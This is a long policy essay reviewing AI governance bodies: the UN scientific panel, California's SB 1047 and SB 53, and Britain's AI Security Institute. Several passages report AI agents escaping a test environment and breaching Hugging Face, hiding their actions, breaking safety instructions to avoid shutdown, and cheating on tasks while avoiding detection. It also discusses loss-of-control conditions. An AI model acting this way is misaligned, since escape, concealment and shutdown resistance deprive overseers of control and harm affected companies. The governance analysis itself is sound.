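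The second edition makes no policy recommendations, because governments with very different policies nominate its panel and a recommendation could drive some of them away. The United States left anyway in 2026, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the report's content. According to Mila, the United Nations panel also avoids recommendations, to keep its work from becoming politicised.

The International AI Safety Report does not always keep to its rule against recommending policies. Its section on cyberattacks makes a vague recommendation that "policymakers must therefore strike a careful balance", which includes supporting open research that strengthens defence and limiting the spread of offensive tools. The report could instead compare specific options, such as compulsory DNA screening and restrictions on biological AI tools, and estimate the costs and effects of each without choosing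 between them. Governments would still make the decision, but with more information.

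## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

About 30 countries nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, so most countries were not represented. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has since published a broad assessment of AI and a short brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Two days after the brief came out, one of the panel's two chairs asked the Security Council to support strict controls on AI developers.

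### How the General Assembly set it up

Governments promised in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's website. Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 created it. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report that should be useful to policy makers without telling them what to do. Between reports it can publish thematic briefs on new issues. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

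The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting that alternates between Geneva and New York. Fudan University describes the two as complementary, with the panel supplying evidence and the Dialogue a place to discuss policy.

The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, voted against, though two of the panel's members are American. Guterres said the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

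Members serve for three years and represent only themselves. They chose as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

Governments had disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that these countries wanted some say in the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council review the panel's annual report. In the end, the UN neither reviews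 nor approves the panel's findings.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, so it had about four months. The report covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
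- governance and reliability

This scope is far broader than that of the second International AI Safety Report, and much of it concerns existing harms and benefits. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better at practice mathematics than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The panel also reports that machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Education and health ministries can use such findings immediately.

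The panel found rapid progress in AI capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. But the panel warned that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and that some can detect when they are being tested. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models and largely choose which results governments see.

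Its main warning is that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". AI could help amateurs misuse biotechnology or carry out cyberattacks, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

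Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall, but they can calculate the load it will bear and add a safety margin. The panel found that developers of AI agents have no equivalent calculation, which is more worrying than the lack of a guarantee by itself.

The panel mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words, and it has no scale like the climate panel's for terms such as "likely". It sometimes presents conflicting studies together. For example, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others in the United States, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. But when it writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems gain autonomy, it doesn't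 say from what level or by how much.

Readers also can't tell what the members disagreed about. The panel's mandate is to record both consensus and disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures the disputes policy makers most need to see. They want the panel to set out competing views and state its confidence in defined terms. The criticism is fair, though 40 people who had just met and work mostly online could hardly have agreed on a full system for this in four months. They could at least have voted on the main findings and published the count.

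### Geneva

Guterres was less restrained than the panel, telling governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). According to Mila, the co-chairs called the report a common baseline. They presented it to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

The panel gave delegations a shared starting point for discussion, but it is hard to find a decision they made because of it. They had little basis for choosing between policies, since the panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and voluntary codes, but found little evidence about which ones work.

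Despite its mandate, the panel made some suggestions. It wrote that institutions need to act on AI agents and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers, a conclusion that suits the panel's interests as a UN body. It suggested that a global AI fund might help countries that can't afford to develop AI themselves. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can invest in its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

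### Does the definition of AI hide the people who make it?

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks the panel's problems begin with its definition. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier official definitions:

| Definition | The system's objectives | The system's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | people design it |
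| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | varies between systems |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | people design it |
| UN panel, 2026 | not mentioned | varies between systems |

The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that policy makers who start from this description will ask what AI does and forget to ask who built it that way. His best example is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning excessive flattery. Companies trained chatbots on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and then released the chatbots. From this account, a reader can see where a regulator might intervene, for instance by requiring companies to test for flattery before release.

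The panel does discuss companies at length elsewhere in the report. It reports that private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also says that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, a passage that Salvaggio praises. His criticism therefore applies more to the definition than to the report as a whole.

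Restoring the 2019 wording would also let a company argue that an agent which did something nobody asked for falls outside the rules, because that wording defines AI as pursuing objectives set by humans. A better definition would state that people design and train AI systems, but that the systems may still behave in ways their makers did not intend. A clear example of such behaviour by AI agents occurred within weeks of the report.

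### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not notice for days, and the FBI became involved. The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. It was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

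On 21 September, the panel published its first thematic brief, which covers this incident. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people want from the system), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

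These are almost the same conditions as in the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, which concluded that the systems of the time were not capable of causing a loss of control. The brief can be consistent with that conclusion because each condition is a matter of degree. An AI system needs less ability to break into one company than to prevent anyone from switching it off, and in July people did stop the agents. The brief also defines loss of control as a lack of *reliable* control. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days before halting them, so whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on how strictly one reads "reliable".

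The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are falling behind AI's abilities. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, strengthening today's safeguards may not be enough, because an agent that understands a safeguard can plan around it. The panel also thought a failure at one company could spread across borders, which would make AI safety a matter of collective security.

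The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as a reason to believe that AI agents will remain controllable.

### How much one incident can prove

The brief came out ten weeks after the attack. The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. The UN panel released an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could read it during their annual week of meetings in New York. This speed means that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes.

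A broad assessment combines many studies, so one faulty study seldom changes the result. A brief on one event depends heavily on what investigators and the companies involved have disclosed. But a real incident can settle an argument that laboratory tests leave open, because nobody can dismiss it as a situation that researchers arranged to make a model misbehave.

One incident shows that agents can escape, but not how often they do. If companies knew of three similar escapes in 3,000 comparable tests, the rate would be about one in 1,000, but if they had run 3 million tests, it would be one in a million. Governments don't know how many tests companies run. They can't be sure how many escapes there have been either, since OpenAI took days to notice this one.

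A brief is also easier to use in an argument. This one makes a single point about one current event, while officials might consult the preliminary report for years on subjects from farming to elections. Within two weeks of the brief's release, National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon's *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) had applied the brief's warning to human rights.

In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of regulation among the likely subjects of its briefs. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why it started with this incident instead, and why it discussed the breach mainly as a failure of the model rather than of the company. They think this presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and distracts governments from legal liability, which governments already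 know how to use.

The panel did say that people had neglected basic security, and it recommended practices from aviation and medicine such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The two explanations are also compatible. OpenAI is responsible for its tests whatever its agents' goals were, just as a chemical company is responsible for a leak even if its engineers don't fully understand the reaction that caused it.

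The emphasis still affects policy. If carelessness was the main cause, fines and inspections should make escapes rare by pushing companies to build better testing environments. But if the training methods mattered more, agents will keep trying to get out even at careful companies, and some will eventually succeed. Both causes were apparently present in July, so the incident can't show which was more important. Governments could learn more by requiring companies to report failed escape attempts as well as successful ones. Frequent attempts inside well-secured environments would support the panel's graver lesson about training methods.

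### Who checks the panel?

Oweke published his article in June, before either document appeared. He argues that a body like this needs political legitimacy, which comes from governments' trust, and scientific credibility, which comes from rigour and freedom from governments' influence. Strengthening one can weaken the other. In the climate and biodiversity bodies, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists judge the evidence. Member states agreed these rules in a plenary. Resolution 79/325 contains no such rules, so the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own.

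This freedom let the panel respond quickly to an incident nobody had planned for. But outsiders can't check whether the panel followed rules it has not published. Governments can also ignore its work as easily as they can ignore the International AI Safety Report.

Another concern is the panel's independence from companies. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They can't outvote the other 36, but there is no published definition of "broad consensus", so it is unclear how much their objections could change. However, excluding them would deprive the panel of people who know how companies build and test these systems.

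In July, the panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues stressed in their July article that the omissions were not evidence of improper influence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to an investor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, and the brief was unflattering to OpenAI, but declarations would let readers judge for themselves.

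### Can a co-chair both assess and advocate?

On 23 September Bengio addressed the Security Council. According to the text that he published, Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, said that AI agents had escaped to cheat on the tasks they had been given and had tried to avoid detection. He then made several demands:

- Developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
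- Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
- Developers should have to carry liability insurance.
- They should have to report all security incidents.

The Security Council does not seem to have adopted any of these measures since. The European Commission's inquiries into agent incidents are based on the EU's own law.

The speech went well beyond the brief. The panel had declined to predict a severe loss of control. Bengio acknowledged that the future is uncertain and debated, but he called the dangers "real and imminent". He did not mention the panel or say that he was speaking only for himself, so delegates who had just received the brief could easily have taken his proposals for the panel's.

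United Nations University (2025) advises scientific bodies like this one to avoid prescriptive policy making. One reason is that readers who know which policy a scientist wants may suspect him of choosing evidence to support it. A government that dislikes licensing, as the United States might, then has an excuse to reject the assessment too. Bengio's work at LawZero adds to the difficulty, because he is trying to build the kind of AI he called for in the speech, AI that is "safe by design".

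There are also good arguments on his side. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the rule against prescription applies to the panel's reports. Someone who concludes that a product could cause a catastrophe has a reason to warn people, and few leading scientists would join a panel that required them to stay silent for three years. Staying silent would not make them neutral either. Bengio's views were well known before his appointment, and a public speech at least lets others dispute them. Ressa also campaigns, though on a different danger, the spread of falsehoods, which she described in an interview with UN News (2026) as an "information Armageddon".

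The National Research Council's 1983 remedy, written reasons and outside review, would help here too, because it lets others check the work no matter who did it. By this standard, the panel's failure to record its disagreements is a bigger problem than Bengio's speech. If the panel had published dissents and reviewers' comments, a delegate who distrusted Bengio could have looked there for evidence that he had pushed the findings too far.

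The panel writes its own rules, so it can still change this. It could publish dissents and declarations of interest, choose a member to present the findings on a subject who is not campaigning on it, and require its chairs to say when they are speaking for themselves. Its next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

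## California's frontier AI law and the expert group behind it

Like the United Nations panel, an expert group in California could only advise, but within four months of its final report the state had turned many of its proposals into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence. The two bills allow a rare comparison in AI policy between one drafted before the experts reported and one drafted afterwards.

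### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some retrained versions of them. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had to:

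- adopt a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely, before starting to train it
- test whether the model could cause critical harm, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, would have approved changes to the computing threshold. It was weaker than the federal board Posner had imagined, which could forbid research projects.

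Eminent researchers disagreed about the bill, so legislators could not settle the matter by deferring to the most distinguished expert. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the modern boom in neural networks. Li argued that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024), which also noted that her own AI company had raised $230 million. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

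In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Much of his criticism concerned the threshold. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions.

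That is a fair objection to measuring danger by size. But Newsom did not say what evidence would have been enough, so nobody could tell when experts had met his condition. Wiener replied that some of the world's leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence.

Newsom said he had asked experts to help California "develop workable guardrails" based on a "science-based trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where the models' abilities were heading (CNN, 2024). Courthouse News names the experts as Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, would therefore help to design its replacement. The group's report was nevertheless harder on the industry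 than this choice might suggest.

### The working group and its method

The group had 23 members, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, the three leaders' institutions. Another 24 people reviewed its draft, including Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Narayanan, who rejects the use of extinction probabilities in policy. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It received more than 60, and academics, companies and civil society organisations each sent at least a quarter of them.

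The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on 17 June and takes no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues took much of their account of AI's abilities and risks from the first International AI Safety Report. They noted that experts expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, but made no forecast and gave no probability of catastrophe. They concentrated on what a state should do while it does not know how AI will develop.

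The expert group says governments should consider evidence from historical comparisons, computer models, simulations and deliberate attempts to make AI systems misbehave, as well as from harm that has already happened. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode.

The nuclear comparison supports acting before harm occurs, but it makes the evidence on AI look stronger than it is. Physicists could predict a nuclear explosion because they had a reliable theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has one for AI catastrophe. Experts on AI have weaker evidence, such as tests in which models deceive their overseers. These tests justify more concern than speculation would, but less than a reliable theory would.

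### Cigarettes, oil and the internet

Most of the argument is based on three historical cases, including tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal regulation overrode tougher state efforts. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about their products' risks.

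The oil industry's history is a reason to check those disclosures. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute thought carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise by 25 per cent by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, but the industry continued to emphasise uncertainty in public. Independent assessors could have told governments what the companies already knew. The episode also shows that simulations can provide good evidence of a harm decades before the worst of it occurs.

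Security is hard to add late, as the history of the internet shows. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. He could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but engineers had built the growing network on designs meant for a small, trusted community, and the weaknesses were hard to remove.

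Some commenters objected that AI companies are more open than tobacco or oil companies were, since they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Bommasani and colleagues answered that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. A more serious difficulty is that the warnings in all three histories were correct, and a policy maker who studies only neglected warnings will learn to trust warnings too much. Saccharin would have made a useful fourth case. Congress required warning labels on it in 1977 and dropped them in 2000, after scientists concluded that the way it caused cancer in rats did not apply to people.

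The bias does less damage here than it might, because the group mostly proposed measures that cost little if the alarm is false.

### Four proposals

**Transparency.** The group wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing and effects on society. It relied on an index that Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had created to score major developers on how much they disclosed. In 2024 the developers averaged 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

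**Third-party assessment.** Outside researchers are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial reason to find a model safe. But companies' terms of service often prohibit such research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a *safe harbour*, or legal protection for good-faith safety research, and the group supported the idea.

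The group recommended an incident reporting system like those in aviation and medicine, where regulators collect reports of accidents and side effects. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The group advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports would not hide the important ones, and widening it as officials learned more.

Lawmakers can set thresholds for which developers a law covers, based on company size, the cost of training, a model's test results or its number of users. A threshold based on the computing power used in training lets developers prepare, because they can estimate that figure before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Models have also improved by using more computing power to answer each question, which a training threshold does not count. The group thought such a threshold should at most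 serve as a first filter. It also warned against relying on company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek in China can build influential models.

### From the report to SB 53

On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, Senator Scott Wiener expanded one of his bills to include new duties for the largest AI companies. He attributed the new provisions to the working group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

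| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Publish safety practices | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Third-party assessment, safe harbour for researchers | Explain the use of third parties |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, narrow at first | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
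| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Consider covering contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
| Coverage | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Computing power only as a first filter | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Highest penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | None proposed | $1 million per violation |

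The law's main requirement is a safety plan. A large developer must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does in response, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages risks from its own internal use. This requirement matches the transparency section of the group's report, and the leading companies had already published such plans voluntarily. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state sets no standards for the plan's content. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

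A company that breaks its own plan can be fined, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. Publicity pushes companies to be more specific, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare the plans, and a company has to justify any important change within 30 days. Nobody yet knows whether publicity or the threat of fines has the stronger effect on how specific the plans are.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The group had asked for this in its discussion of pre-release testing. About every three months, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. The group's final report emphasized internal use more than its draft had, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in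 July 2026 were running inside a company.

The incident system closely follows the group's design, including voluntary reports from the public. A yearly review of the law's thresholds, which starts in January 2027, also follows the design closely. In that review, the Department of Technology must consider almost the same three questions the group had listed: whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

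Other provisions came from SB 1047, including a ban on misleading statements about safety and CalCompute, a plan for public computing power for researchers. CalCompute is still awaiting money from the state budget. The working group had treated public computing resources as outside its scope.

The law departs from the group's advice in one important respect. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, and it exempts companies with less revenue from most duties. A company with $400 million in revenue and a dangerous model would have to report incidents, but it could release the model without publishing a safety plan or any risk assessment. The legislature acknowledged in the law's text that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Newsom may have accepted the threshold this time because the duties were lighter than in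 SB 1047, so a badly set threshold would do less harm.

### What the law left out

SB 53 doesn't require companies to undergo audits, be able to shut down their models or withhold unreasonably dangerous ones, and it doesn't create a board of experts. It also lacks the safe harbour for outside researchers, although this would have placed little burden on companies and produced the kind of evidence the group wanted. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

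Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the law's protections for whistleblowers. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that colleagues skipped a safety test must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. The expert group had pointed out that a dangerous act may break a company's policy without breaking any law.

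The penalties are small too. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and the largest developers earn far more.

The group called its approach "trust but verify". SB 53 follows the trust part of that approach more closely than the verification part. The state can punish false statements, but it has few independent ways to detect them.

### The law in 2026

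In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence for later policy, which would ease the evidence dilemma. Several of them had helped to write the 2025 report. By the time their guide appeared in November, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI and one of the writers had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Few people have the right knowledge, so such moves are hard to avoid, but they put former colleagues both at companies the law regulates and in the state government.

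The public cannot yet see how much evidence the law has produced. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary, with the names removed, is due from January 2027. For now, outsiders can judge the system only by incidents that became public in other ways.

SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called this a mistake. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and none of these is known to have happened in the breach. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A company's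 lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behavior in July met those conditions.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

The working group is partly responsible, since it advised starting with a narrow definition. But it also wrote that the criteria should be broad enough to catch unforeseen dangers, and it noted that reporting systems in other fields collect reports of near misses. Airlines report near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A law that requires reports only after a death will produce little evidence about rare catastrophes, for which evidence is scarcest.

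When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied the approach, passing laws built on safety plans, transparency and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

The federal government has tried to stop state laws of this kind. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and California was still implementing the law in November 2026.

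### How much evidence should come first?

Two papers from 2025 disagree about what to learn from disputes like the one over SB 1047. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and others, including the three leaders of the California group, argued that policy should use the best available evidence and help to produce more. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to the wider movement for such policy. They value evidence but warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

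Casper and colleagues want the first AI regulations to make risks easier to find and study, which is close to what the California group recommended. Both use the history of tobacco and oil. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Casper and colleagues more worried about what happens while a government waits.

California's experience supports their worry about delay. SB 1047 would have required independent audits from January 2026. Eleven months later, California was still only recommending mandatory independent testing. The governor's veto also fits their description, because he called for evidence without saying how much.

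It is harder to show that the delay did damage. OpenAI stopped its agents in July once it noticed them, so a legal duty to have a shutdown procedure might not have helped. An auditor might have found the weakness in the testing environment, or checked the paperwork and missed it. Commenters on the 2025 draft had warned that AI auditing lacked agreed standards and that outside evaluators struggled to get access to models. An audit requirement in 2026 could have given the public false confidence, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

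The case for laws that generate evidence fared no better in its first year. California changed course in 2026 because of escapes that came to light outside SB 53's reporting system. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The idea could still work with a better definition of an incident. It would also help if legislators decided in advance how to act on the results, for example by making audits compulsory after a certain number of escapes in a year. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company can always say that the evidence is not yet strong enough.

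Newsom's order also convened a second expert group. Its four members included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who had reviewed the first group's draft. After consulting them, the state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, about two months after the order. The first group had taken almost nine months. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency wants the state to set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

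The agency also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, a large shift from the administration's position in the veto message. Dozens of escapes had given the administration direct evidence that better containment was needed, but nobody has yet observed a catastrophe from self-improving AI. A cap would therefore rest on the broader kinds of evidence that the 2025 report defended, such as tests, trends and reasoning about possible consequences.

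Legislators introduced bills on both subjects on 7 December. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. The more aggressive SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies may spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

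## Government testing institutes and the EU's alert panel

California's first expert group based its advice on published research and what companies chose to disclose, without testing AI models itself. In 2023 Britain and the United States set up institutes whose scientists could test the most advanced models, often before release. The European Union's AI Act instead provides for a panel of independent scientists who can warn the European Commission, the EU's executive body, about a dangerous model. The Commission can then compel the model's maker to cooperate, which neither institute can do.

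### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. Sunak did not want to rely on the companies to judge the danger. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report.

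He announced the AI Safety Institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the institute's task was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI and that it would not be a regulator.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to Chi Onwurah's parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory because the most advanced models have security weaknesses that could threaten national security. A government that wants to use these models in defence also has a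 reason to hope they pass their tests. But intelligence agencies know things about real attackers that civilian researchers do not.

The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government promised it another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

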